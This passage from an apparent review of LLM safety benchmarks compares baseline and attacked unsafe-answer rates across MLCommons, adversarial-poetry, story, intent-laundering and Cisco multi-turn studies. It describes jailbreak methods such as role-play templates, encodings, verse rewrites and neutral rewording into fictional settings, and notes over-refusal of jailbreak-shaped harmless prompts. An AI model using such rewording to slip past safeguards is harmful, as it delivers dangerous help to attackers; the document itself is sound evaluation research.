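Goel and colleagues also calculated how much each attack, or tactic, changed each system's safe rate. Under all but one of the tactics, at least one system gave fewer harmful answers than it had to plain requests. Under all but one, at least one system's safe rate fell by more than 30 points. Since no system did better under attack overall, any system that gained under one tactic must have lost under others. The effect of a tactic therefore depended on the system, as it did in HarmBench with R2D2 and GPT-4 Turbo, and this interaction seems to be more common here.

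A small side test of two tactics on five systems that accept images as well as text showed the same thing more starkly. The first tactic got a harmful answer every time from one system, never from another, and at various rates in between from the other three. The second lowered every system's safe rate by 3 to 20 points. A tester who used only the second tactic would have thought the five systems were fairly similar.

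The headline drop gives each tactic equal weight, so weak tactics lower it. If 19 tactics produce an average drop of 19.8 points, adding a twentieth with no effect lowers the average to 18.8, although no system has changed. Goel and colleagues conclude that results "will depend critically on the choice of tactics" and that testers should choose tactics representative of real attacks. This is a serious limitation for a benchmark that gives each system one headline number. Outsiders cannot easily judge how representative the tactics are, because MLCommons keeps them secret to stop attackers from copying them and developers from training against them.

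Version 0.7 was meant to make the choice of attacks less arbitrary. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) searched the literature from 2015 to 2025 and sorted each attack into exactly one category, based on how it manipulates the model. They warned that well-publicised role-play templates tend to dominate informal collections, and that a system may appear more robust than before only because the attacks have changed. They withheld scores because nobody had yet measured the judge's reliability separately for each kind of attack.

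A classification of attacks lets a tester say which kinds a benchmark covers. The measured drop in safety also depends on how much each kind counts towards the average, which the classification doesn't determine.

### Eight named systems in October 2026

For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues chose the open-weight chat models with the most downloads in the previous month, with at most one per company in each of two size classes, divided at 31 billion parameters. Ten models qualified, but two became unavailable on the hosting service before testing finished.

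The 264 seeds cover eleven hazards, with 24 seeds for each. MLCommons left out its twelfth hazard, specialised advice, where a model mainly has to add a disclaimer that an attacker would ignore. The testers ran twelve attacks and excluded one from the results because of a problem with the judge.

Maple and colleagues screened about 12,000 requests on their twelve trial systems and kept 75 for each hazard, from which two people picked 24 short, direct seeds that were easy to alter. Every seed had drawn a harmful answer from at least two of the trial systems (17%). On the eight systems in the main test, however, the seeds about violent crime drew harmful answers only 1.56% of the time, so screening on one group of systems didn't determine the baseline for another. Some of the trial systems were presumably weaker, and some of the original failures may have been chance or errors by the judge.

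Overall, the unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a drop in safety of 7.57 points. The systems differed a great deal:

| System | Size class | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B | Smaller | About 21 points on average |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Larger | 3.3 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 | Larger | Below zero |

The fifth larger system was MiniMax M2.7. The drops for all eight systems averaged 7.57 points, for a total of about 61. The drops for the three smaller systems total roughly 63, an average of about 21, so the average drop for the five larger systems must have been slightly below zero.

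Maple and colleagues call the difference between the size classes preliminary. The small number of systems is one reason for caution. Another is that Gemma 4 31B is at the dividing line and was counted as a larger system. If it had been counted as a smaller one, the smaller systems' average drop would have been below 16 points.

The attacks may also have suited some systems better than others, because the testers chose each attack's settings by what worked best on three models. One of the three, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the smaller systems in the main test, and one attack used it to write prompts. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen's drop may be too high as a result. Tuning can't fully explain large drops, though. DeepSeek-R1 was another of the three models, and its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored as safer under attack than without it.

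The kind of attack mattered at least as much as the system. Role-play and template attacks produced harmful answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request inside a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct instructions to ignore the rules, and small changes to spelling or wording all fell between 12.0% and 14.9%. Compared with the 11.08% baseline, safety fell by about 25 points under role-play and 22 under structured formats, but by only 1 to 4 points under the weaker kinds. A benchmark made up of the two strongest kinds would have shown an average drop of around 23 points for the same eight systems, while one made up of the weaker kinds would have shown a drop of only a few points.

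### What a negative drop means

A system with a negative drop gives fewer harmful answers under attack than to plain requests. This can only happen if it gives harmful answers to some plain requests, and MLCommons selected its seeds in a way that made such answers more likely.

Maple and colleagues offer several explanations. A system may fail to understand or follow the altered request, and so give a harmless answer. The judge may fail to understand a disguised answer and so pass it as safe. The system may recognise a jailbreak attempt and refuse for that reason, or it may be robust. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

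Confusion seems the least likely explanation. Weaker models should be confused more often, as GPT-3.5 Turbo was by Base64, yet the smaller systems were the ones that lost about 21 points. Judge error is more plausible for encodings than for role-play, where the answer is usually in ordinary language. Recognition of the attack has a clear precedent in HarmBench, where the later GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer with well-known templates than without them. MLCommons uses only attacks already in circulation, so developers could have trained against them.

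If systems resist attacks because they recognize the form of a jailbreak, they will also refuse harmless requests in the same form, so part of their apparent robustness is over-refusal. Maple and colleagues suggest that future versions of the benchmark could test separately whether the jailbreak or the hazard triggers a refusal. A simple way to start would be to apply the same attacks to harmless requests. Wei and colleagues found Claude's over-refusal this way in 2023.

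Some of the smaller drops may be mostly noise. Each system answered 264 plain requests, so with a true unsafe rate of 11%, the measured rate would have a standard error of about 1.9 points from chance alone. Using the same seeds in both rounds should cancel some of this error. Still, a drop within a point or two of zero is weak evidence of a real change, and even GPT-OSS's 3.3-point drop may not be clearly above zero.

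A negative drop can also hide successful attacks, because it is a net figure. Suppose a system gives harmful answers to 11 of 100 plain requests. Under attack, it refuses 8 of those 11 but gives harmful answers to 5 others that it had refused before. The attacked unsafe rate is 8%, so the drop is −3 points. But an attacker who tries both the plain and the altered version of each request gets harmful answers to 16 of the 100. Goel and colleagues proposed counting the changes in each direction separately, which the paired design makes easy. They suggest that many changes in both directions are a sign that a system's baseline safety and its resistance to attack are more independent of each other.

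DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a negative drop in the MLCommons benchmark, but its safety fell by close to 100 points in another test. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model refused every plain harmful request but gave harmful answers to 98% to 100% of them under other attacks. These requests were about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, a narrower range than MLCommons covers. Still, the difference is so large that neither drop is probably a fixed property of the model.

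### Why 19.8 and 7.6 points are not comparable

The average drop was 19.8 points in October 2025 and 7.6 in October 2026. Maple and colleagues do not interpret the difference as progress, because the systems, seeds, attacks and judge all changed between the two versions. They point out that several large systems with small or negative drops lowered the new average, while the three smaller systems, at about 21 points, were close to the old average.

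The baseline unsafe rate also changed, from 20.1% in version 0.5 to 11.1% in version 1.0. Attacks raised it to 2.0 times the baseline in version 0.5 and 1.7 times in version 1.0. The drop in safety shrank by more than half in percentage points, but the multiple fell by only about 15%. Neither comparison is sound, but the choice of measure greatly affects how much progress there seems to be.

The results for individual hazards confirm that the two versions tested different things. Hate was the safest category on plain requests in version 0.5, with 11% of answers unsafe, but it tied for second worst in version 1.0, with 18%. The unsafe rate for violent crime fell from 25% to under 2%. Across the eleven hazards that both versions cover, the correlation between the old and new baseline rates is only 0.08. Since systems did well on different hazards in the two versions, there is little reason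 to expect the versions' drops in safety under attack to be on the same scale.

A sound comparison over time would keep the original systems, seeds, attacks and judge fixed and add new systems. This would show whether newer models resist the old attacks better, but not whether they resist new attacks. It would also become less useful as developers trained against the fixed set.

### The hazard table as a worked example

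Version 1.0 reports its rates by hazard, averaged over the eight systems. The table shows the difference between predicting safety under attack and predicting how much safety falls.

| Hazard | Baseline unsafe | Attacked unsafe | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
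| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The baseline rates have a variance of 39.1, and the attacked rates have a variance of 6.5. Their covariance is 8.0, so their correlation is 8.0/√(39.1 × 6.5), or about 0.50.

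The drop's covariance with the baseline unsafe rate is 8.0 − 39.1 = −31.1, and the drop's variance is 39.1 + 6.5 − 2 × 8.0 = 29.6. The correlation between the baseline unsafe rate and the drop is therefore −31.1/√(39.1 × 29.6), or about −0.91.

Mathematical coupling accounts for nearly all of the second figure. Version 0.5 makes this clearer, because its hazards behaved quite differently:

| | Version 0.5, 12 hazards | Version 1.0, 11 hazards |
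|---|---|---|
| Correlation of baseline and attacked unsafe rates | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Correlation of baseline unsafe rate and drop | −0.92 | −0.91 |
| The same correlation if the two rates were unrelated | −0.90 | −0.93 |
| Extra points unsafe under attack for each 10 extra at baseline | 4.2 | 2.0 |

In version 0.5, the baseline was a good guide to which hazards would be worst under attack, but in version 1.0 it was a mediocre one. The correlation between the baseline and the drop is almost identical in both versions, so it doesn't reflect this change in how well the baseline predicts safety under attack.

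The last row is more useful because it shows how much attacks narrowed the differences between hazards. A hazard that started ten points worse than another typically ended about four points worse under attack in version 0.5 and about two points worse in version 1.0.

The correlation of 0.50 is uncertain because it is based on only eleven hazards. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.14 to 0.85, and leaving out sexual content raises the correlation to 0.65. The baselines also come from small counts. Eight systems each answered 24 plain seed prompts per hazard, giving 192 answers, so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents three harmful answers.

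Sexual content is the only hazard for which safety rose under attack. One possible reason is that a plain request for explicit material can look like an ordinary writing task, and adding a jailbreak makes it more suspicious.

All of these correlations are across hazards and can't be applied to models, because each rate in the table pools eight systems and averages away the differences between them. The table can show that attacks bring the most firmly refused topics closer to the rest, but not whether a system that refuses more plain requests than its rivals will stay ahead of them under attack. Refusal rates with and without attacks could correlate strongly across hazards even if they were unrelated across systems, because some topics are harder for every system to refuse.

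### Related but separate properties

MLCommons has softened its view of how baseline safety relates to jailbreak resistance. In version 0.5, Goel and colleagues treated the two as independent characteristics of a system because they had seen that a system could be strong in one but not the other. In version 1.0, Maple and colleagues call them "related but separate". They argue that two systems with similar baselines can differ widely in how easily an attacker gets past their safeguards, and that a system with a weaker baseline can lose less safety under attack.

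The newer wording fits the evidence better. Two of the three safest systems in version 0.5 finished in the top grade under attack, which would be surprising if the properties were independent. The argument that a weaker system can lose less is about the size of the drop, not the level of safety under attack. MLCommons seems to recognise this difference, since it bases the jailbreak resistance grade on the rate of unsafe responses under attack and reports the drop beside it as an explanation.

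Neither paper reports the correlation between baseline and attacked rates across systems. The eight systems in version 1.0 would be too few to estimate it well, since an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9. With the 39 systems in version 0.5, the same result would narrow the range to between 0.2 and 0.7. MLCommons could publish the correlation, overall and for each tactic, without naming any system or attack.

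## The same requests in verse, literary style and neutral wording

MLCommons averages the drop in safety over many attacks, which makes it hard to tell what any one change to a request does. Some researchers have tried a simpler test that keeps the harmful aim and changes only the wording, rewriting the request as a poem, a story or neutral prose. Each request is still a single message in readable language. The researchers also publish rates for named models, so readers can calculate how well the baseline predicted each model's result.

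### Twelve hundred requests in verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from nine companies. They took 1,200 requests from AILuminate, the MLCommons safety test, and had DeepSeek-R1 turn each one into a poem. They told it to keep the task and the type of hazard and to add nothing that would make the request more harmful. Each model received every request once in plain form and once in verse. Three open-weight models judged the answers by majority vote, and people reviewed the uncertain cases.

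Verse raised the average unsafe rate from 8.1% to 43.1%, so safety fell by 35 points. Goel and colleagues' templates and encodings lowered it by 19.8 points, although on different models and with a different judge. Bisconti and colleagues also wrote 20 poems by hand, which drew harmful answers 62% of the time. The 1,200 machine-made poems are more useful here because each can be compared with the same request in plain wording.

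The average conceals very large differences between models (all figures are unsafe rates in per cent):

| Model | Plain | Verse | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.5 | 71.9 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.8 | 65.8 | 58.0 |
| Magistral Medium | 22.9 | 77.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.9 | 55.4 | 52.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 7.8 | 35.6 | 27.7 |
| Grok 4 | 16.0 | 34.4 | 18.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.8 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
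| GPT-5 | 1.1 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.6 | −1.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast had almost identical baselines, but Gemini's safety fell twice as much. Qwen3-Max and Claude Haiku 4.5 were less than a point apart on plain requests and 55 points apart in verse. Grok 4 was twice as likely as DeepSeek V3.2 to answer a plain harmful request, but half as likely to answer one in verse.

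### How much the baseline predicted

Despite these pairs, the plain unsafe rate predicted the verse unsafe rate fairly well across the 25 models. The rank correlation between the two is 0.77, close to the figures for HarmBench. The seven models with the lowest plain rates, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, were also the seven safest in verse.

The rank correlation between the baseline unsafe rate and the drop is 0.60, so models that started out less safe tended to lose more safety. This is the opposite of the pattern across hazards in the MLCommons results, where the worst baselines went with the smallest drops. Mathematical coupling can't explain the correlation here. The standard deviation across models was 6.6 points on plain requests and 28 in verse. With those spreads, two unrelated rates would give a Pearson correlation of about −0.23 between baseline unsafe rate and drop, but the actual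 figure is 0.54.

In a straight-line fit across the 25 models, each extra point of unsafe answers at baseline corresponds to about 2.9 extra points in verse. A lead of a few points at baseline therefore widened in verse, on average, whereas the attacks in the MLCommons tests shrank the differences between hazards. The line predicts individual models poorly, typically missing by about 20 points.

The baseline was much less useful for choosing among models that had all done well. Eight models had baselines below 3%, and the rank correlation between their plain and verse rates was only 0.12. This is the range restriction described earlier, and sampling error makes it worse. Haiku and Qwen3-Max differed by 0.66 points at baseline, or about eight answers in 1,200, which could easily be chance. Seven of the eight models gave harmful answers to fewer than 10% of the poems, but the other did so for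 55%.

Among the other 17 models, whose baselines range from 3.9% to 22.9%, the correlation is 0.46. So a good part of the 0.77 correlation comes from the difference between the OpenAI and Anthropic models and the rest.

A model's developer predicts its verse rate better than its baseline rate does, accounting for 95% of the variation compared with 48%. There are nine developers and only 25 models, so grouping the models at random would account for about a third of the variation, but that is still far below 95%. Google's three models all fell between 64.8% and 66.7% in verse. Bisconti and colleagues likewise concluded that the provider mattered more than size or capability. Models from one company presumably share training data, training methods and sometimes filters, and these results cannot show which of them matters.

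The results by hazard category differ slightly from the results by model. The rank correlation between the twelve categories' unsafe-answer rates in plain wording and in verse is only 0.26, although Bisconti and colleagues write that the categories' relative sensitivity stayed stable. Requests that threatened privacy ranked in the middle at baseline, with 8% unsafe answers, but had the highest rate in verse, at 53%. Sexual content had the second-highest baseline rate and the lowest verse rate. It also had the smallest drop in safety in both MLCommons tests, so models' safety on this subject seems to depend less on how a request is phrased.

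### Small and large models from the same family

Bisconti and colleagues report that smaller models refused more often than larger ones from the same company. Their main example is the GPT-5 family. On the 20 handwritten poems, GPT-5 nano had an unsafe rate of 0%, GPT-5 mini 5% and GPT-5 10%. Those rates represent zero, one and two poems, which would be very weak evidence alone, but the order was the same on the 1,200 machine-made poems, at 1.5%, 3.7% and 6.1%.

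They suggest two explanations. A small model may fail to work out what a metaphor refers to, and so never recover the harmful request, or it may default to refusing unusual prompts. Under the first explanation, the small model would be safe only because it can't understand the request, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Base64.

The pattern doesn't hold in several other families:

| Family | Smaller model, verse | Larger model, verse |
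|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 23.3% (20B) | 8.9% (120B) |
| Llama 4 | 49.6% (Scout) | 43.4% (Maverick) |
| Qwen3 | 69.1% (32B) | 55.4% (Max) |
| Mistral | 65.5% (Small) | 69.4% (Large) |

In the first three families, the larger model was safer, by up to 14 points. Among the Claude models, Haiku was safest, but the mid-sized Sonnet 4.5 was less safe than the larger Opus 4.1. The claim that small models resist verse better therefore holds for GPT-5 and a few others, but not in general. A later section covers the larger literature on model size.

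### Do the same models resist other literary styles?

A model that resists harmful requests in verse might not resist other kinds of rewording. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) tested a second attack on the same 25 models and one newer one. They wrote 40 short cyberpunk stories containing harmful content and asked each model for a structural analysis of the plot. This attack combines a change of style with a fictional setting and a task that looks legitimate.

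The stories produced harmful answers 71% of the time. For the 25 models in both tests, the rank correlation between the verse and story rates is 0.71, so the models' order carried over reasonably well. The plain AILuminate baseline predicts the story rates less well, with a rank correlation of 0.52. This comparison is a little unfair to the baseline, because the stories' requests differ from AILuminate's and focus more on weapons, hacking and loss of control over AI systems. The rates for handwritten and machine-made poems agree much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, even though their requests also differ.

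The models' absolute rates changed far more than their ranking. GPT-5 nano went from 1.5% in verse to 38% with stories, and GPT-5 mini went from 3.7% to 35%. Size made little difference this time. Small models averaged 66%, and mid-sized and large models both averaged 72%.

In April 2026, a larger benchmark tested 31 models, most of them newer, on AILuminate tasks rewritten in several styles drawn from the humanities. The average unsafe rate rose from 3.84% on the original requests to 55.75% on the rewritten ones, so safety fell by about 52 points. The unsafe rate ranged from 36.8% to 65.0% depending on the style.

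Five models appear in all three tests under the same name:

| Model | Plain AILuminate, 2025 | Verse | Stories | Several styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 33% | 25.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.8% | 8.9% | 57% | 55.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9% | 23.3% | 77% | 59.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 43.4% | 88% | 63.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5% | 49.6% | 94% | 61.5% |

The models' safety ranking barely changes from column to column, and their ranking on plain requests is nearly the same. But the gaps between models change greatly. GPT-OSS 120B was 41 points safer than Llama 4 Scout in verse, but only 6 points safer with several styles. An estimate of GPT-OSS 120B's drop based on the verse test would have been 8 points, which is off by more than 40.

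Part of the 52-point drop may come from the judging. The judge in the April test had instructions to call an answer unsafe when in doubt, and an answer to a literary prompt is more likely to raise doubt than a flat refusal. That rule would raise the rate of answers judged unsafe more under attack than at baseline, but it seems unlikely to account for most of the drop.

Developers again differed more than their baselines of under 4% would suggest. On the rewritten requests, Anthropic's three models ranged from 9% to 26% and Google's four from 68% to 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini were at 30% and 23%, while its two open-weight GPT-OSS models were in the high fifties. The developer accounts for 83% of the variation between models, less than in the verse test but well above the roughly 37% that random grouping would give. Claude Haiku, the safest model in the verse test, was the least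 safe of the three Claude models here, although it was also the oldest of them.

Rates on the rewritten requests ranged from 9% to 81%, while rates on the plain requests averaged less than 4%. A tester would therefore need thousands of plain requests to tell most of the models apart.

### Taking out the alarming words

Poems and stories are unusual prompts, so a model might fail on them simply because they are strange. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) suspected a more basic problem with the plain requests themselves. Both work at Labelbox, which supplies data for training and testing AI.

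Golchin and Wetter examined two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and the standard part of HarmBench, and found the same loaded expressions repeatedly. Many requests name a crime outright or add that the user wants to avoid getting caught. Golchin and Wetter call these expressions "triggering cues" and argue that even an unskilled criminal would seldom use them. The requests within each set are also repetitive. By an automatic measure of similarity, more than 45% of the requests in AdvBench were nearly identical to another request in the set. At a looser threshold, only 11% of AdvBench counted as unique, compared with 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems.

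Near-duplicate requests make a baseline refusal rate less precise than the number of requests implies. If a model refuses one request about identity theft, it will probably refuse five near-copies, so the tester learns about one subject rather than six. Golchin and Wetter removed close duplicates, which left 207 of AdvBench's 520 requests and all 200 of HarmBench's.

GPT-5.1 then rewrote each request, replacing words that had negative associations with neutral or positive ones and moving real people, institutions and situations into an invented setting such as a game world. The rewrites were meant to keep the harmful aim and all the relevant details. A further 288 requests from StrongREJECT, a third set not used to design the method, served as a check.

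GPT-5.1 also acted as judge. For a plain request, it decided only whether the answer was unsafe. An answer to a rewritten request had to be both unsafe with respect to the original aim and practical enough to use in the real world. The test for rewritten requests was thus the stricter of the two. Each figure below is an average over ten models:

| Request set | Plain | Rewritten once | Drop in points |
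|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.9% | 87.5% | 83.7 |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 79.1% | 68.6 |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% | 88.1% | 84.5 |

After a single rewrite, every model had an unsafe rate of at least 70.5% on each of the three sets. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GLM 5.1 had that lowest rate, on HarmBench. When Golchin and Wetter gave the rewriter its failed attempts and let it try again a few times, every model's final unsafe rate was 90% or more.

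The rate of harmful answers to plain requests barely predicted the rate for rewritten ones. The rank correlation between the two is 0.20 for AdvBench, −0.11 for HarmBench and 0.42 for StrongREJECT, and with ten models none of these is clearly different from zero. On HarmBench, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 0.5% of plain requests and 89% of rewritten ones, while Grok 4 went from 36% to 80%. GPT-4o's safety therefore fell twice as much as Grok 4's, and GPT-4o ended up less safe.

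The ten models' baselines on AdvBench and HarmBench have a rank correlation of 0.97, so noise in the baselines is not the problem. The plain requests measured something stable about these models, but it had little to do with how they handled rewritten requests. After rewriting, the rank correlation between the two sets was only 0.50, partly because the models were bunched together near the top of the scale.

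As with the MLCommons hazards, this bunching makes the correlation between the baseline unsafe rate and the drop in safety negative, at −0.84 on HarmBench, −0.49 on AdvBench and −0.30 on StrongREJECT. In the verse test it was positive, at 0.60. So whether safer models lose more or less safety under rewording depends on whether the attack works on nearly all the models or only some.

### Are the rewritten requests equally harmful?

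The large drops would mean little if rewriting had made the dangerous requests harmless, so Golchin and Wetter told the judge the original harmful aim and asked whether the answer served it. Three human experts then rated 100 of the answers, and the judge agreed with their majority view 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality.

Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Most answers fell under the same label, which raises agreement by chance. Golchin and Wetter point out that the judge agreed with the human majority more often than the humans agreed with each other (82% on safety and 77% on practicality), but the majority label of three people is more stable than one person's label and so easier to match. Another concern is that GPT-5.1 wrote the requests it later judged.

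None of this is enough to explain the result. Even if the judge agreed with the experts only 83% of the time, the low end of the 95% confidence interval, and every disagreement were a false alarm, the unsafe rate on rewritten AdvBench requests would still be about 70%, compared with 4% on the plain ones.

The poems raise a similar doubt, because a poem can stay in its original hazard category and still ask for something vaguer. Bisconti and colleagues discarded the few poems (under 1%) that no longer matched their category. Their judges also counted willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, so an answer could be marked unsafe without giving usable help. They checked the judges against 2,100 human labels on 600 answers and report strong agreement. *Intent Laundering* uses a stricter test of practicality, which gives some evidence that rewording can produce usable answers as well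 as compliant-sounding ones.

### Do plain tests measure a reaction to words?

Golchin and Wetter draw the strong conclusion from their drops that models refuse plain requests largely because of the triggering cues. *The AI safety illusion* (Golchin, 2026) argues that current test sets measure sensitivity to these cues more than resistance to real risks. On this view, a model can have a high baseline refusal rate because it reacts to the cues, much as a spam filter can score well on messages that all contain the word "lottery" by detecting that word.

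There is good evidence that standard requests are blunter than a careful attacker's would be, and that a model that refuses them may still help someone who chooses better words. But the argument's stronger claim, that models respond to the words and hardly at all to the intent, does not follow from the experiment.

The rewriting made the wording neutral and also moved the request into a fictional game world. A fictional setting can work as a jailbreak by itself, as role-play did in the MLCommons test, so it may explain some of the 80-point drops. Separating the two effects would require one set of requests with neutral wording and a real setting, and another with alarming wording and a fictional setting.

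The rewriter also had instructions to leave the harmful purpose unstated, so that a reader could only infer it. A model that answers a rewritten request may do so because the words that usually trigger a refusal are gone, or because the request contains too little evidence of harm to justify refusing. In the second case, the model is like a shopkeeper who would refuse to sell a knife to a man who announces a stabbing, but sells one to a man who asks for a kitchen knife and gives no sign of what he wants it for. The answer can be equally dangerous in both cases. Better training might teach a model to recognize harmful requests in neutral wording, but it can't reveal an intention that the request doesn't show.

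Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*. They tested Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model that gave harmful answers to 10% of AILuminate requests in prose and 47% in verse. They took 30 pairs of poems and plain requests, removed poetic devices from the poems one at a time, and added them to the prose.

No single literary device determined whether a request was refused. Removing the rhyme from the poems turned 5 of the 30 harmful answers into refusals, and adding rhyme to the plain requests turned 7 of 30 refusals into harmful answers. Sorokoletova and colleagues examined those seven and attributed the change to the milder synonyms they had to substitute for alarming words to make the lines rhyme, rather than to the rhyme itself.

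So they tested the vocabulary separately, putting the explicit harmful terms from the plain requests back into the poems and taking them out of the prose. This consistently changed whether the model refused, while swapping in moderately neutral words did not. This is the best evidence for the trigger-word explanation, because the words changed while the format stayed the same. It also fits Chua and colleagues' finding that rewriting a request's meaning weakened the model's internal signal of harm.

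This was a small experiment on one mid-sized model, run by the same research group that had proposed the verse attack. Sorokoletova and colleagues attribute the success of poems to an accumulation of irregularities, of which missing trigger words are only one. Measurements of the model's attention (how much weight it gives to each part of the text as it writes) separated poems from prose almost perfectly, but were much worse at predicting which poems would draw a harmful answer. The model apparently detected the verse form, but this didn't determine whether it refused.

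GPT-5 and the three Claude models gave harmful answers to fewer than 10% of the poems. This is hard to explain if refusal depends only on alarming vocabulary, because they should then have failed as badly as DeepSeek's models did. They may recognise harmful aims behind figurative language, or they may refuse strange-looking poems regardless of content, which would be over-refusal. In the story test, Bisconti and colleagues noticed that even resistant models seldom identified the harmful content when they refused, and suspected that the refusals came from general caution rather than recognition.

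Some models probably react more to trigger words than others, which would help explain why models with equal baselines show such different drops in safety. A model that reacts to alarming words and one that reacts to a request's meaning can both score 2% on requests full of those words. Plain requests that avoid the words but keep a real setting and a clear purpose should distinguish the two models. Harmless requests that contain the words would provide a second check, since only the model that reacts to vocabulary should refuse them.

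## Fifteen closed models under single prompts and conversations

A request in verse or neutral wording still requires only one decision from the model, while a multi-turn attack requires it to keep tracking where the conversation is going. A model that handles single messages well may therefore not handle multi-turn attacks well.

In May 2026 the networking company Cisco published *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which compares how models respond to single prompts and to multi-turn attacks. Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Outsiders can use closed models only as an online service. Each model received the same 2,006 single prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks (6,986 across all models).

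### The paired rates

Conley and Chang give both unsafe rates for nine models. The single-prompt rates for the other six come from other sources. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) gives 3.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Three more can be calculated from the combined scores on Cisco's public leaderboard, which Shvartsman lists in *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard*. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explain that a model's combined score is the average of its safe rates in the two tests, so the single-prompt rate can be worked out from the combined score and the known conversation rate. The last two fall within the range Cisco gives for all the Claude models, 2.19% to 3.64%.

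| Model | Unsafe, single prompts | Unsafe, conversation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
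| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.20% | +12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2% to 3.6% | 13.53% | +10 to +11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2% to 3.6% | 13.36% | +10 to +11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 2.6% | 12.97% | about +10 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | about 9.6% | 12.61% | about +3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | about 9.6% | 12.18% | about +3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

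Between single prompts and conversation, the unsafe rate rose by more than 15 points for five models and fell by more than 15 points for three. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning were nearly tied on single prompts but 80 points apart in conversation. GPT-5.4 gave eleven more unsafe answers than Claude Opus 4.5 to the 2,006 single prompts, a difference that could easily be chance. In conversation, its unsafe rate was more than twice as high. GPT-5.4 was also safer than its Mini and Nano versions on single prompts, but gave unsafe answers about twice as often as they did in conversation.

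The seven models with rates between 11% and 16% in the conversation column are hard to tell apart. With 466 attacks, a rate of 13% has a margin of error of about three points either way. The real margin is probably wider, because the attacks come in groups of about five on the same subject and so are not independent.

### Both tests were attacks

The single-prompt rates in this table measure safety against a set of attacks, not against plain harmful requests. Cisco's leaderboard lists 55 types of single prompt, and only one is called a direct question. Most of the others are encodings, role-play templates and similar tricks that fit into one message. Cisco's team also built the collection partly from prompts with high success rates. A model could fail on a third of these prompts and still refuse nearly every plain harmful request. The comparison therefore tests whether safety against one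 attack set predicts safety against another, and the changes in the table are not drops from a plain baseline.

This makes the results for the three Nova models less puzzling. Amazon's models may be weak against single-message tricks that the conversational attacker did not use. The two tests also differed in subject matter. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice drew the most unsafe answers from single prompts, while murder was the worst subject in conversation, at 61%. The tests may also have labelled answers differently, since Conley and Chang used the outcomes recorded in Cisco's data and did not judge the answers again. Sambamoorthy and colleagues warn that some cloud services apply content filters that testers can't turn off, and a filter may work better on one kind of attack than on the other. The published rates are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

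### How well single prompts predicted the order

Across the nine models with exact figures, the rank correlation between the two unsafe rates is 0.40. These nine include the eight models whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, which Conley and Chang discuss individually for that reason, so the selection favours models whose single-prompt rate poorly predicted their rate in conversations. With all 15 models, the correlation rises to between 0.48 and 0.51, depending on the exact single-prompt rates of two Claude models for which only a range is available.

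The Nova models affect the correlation more than the missing six do. Without the Nova models, the correlation is 0.89 for the remaining six of the nine and about 0.6 for the remaining twelve of the 15. There is no good reason to exclude them, since a buyer might be considering one, but a result that depends this much on one company's products is fragile. For a correlation of 0.5 across 15 models, a rough 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.8.

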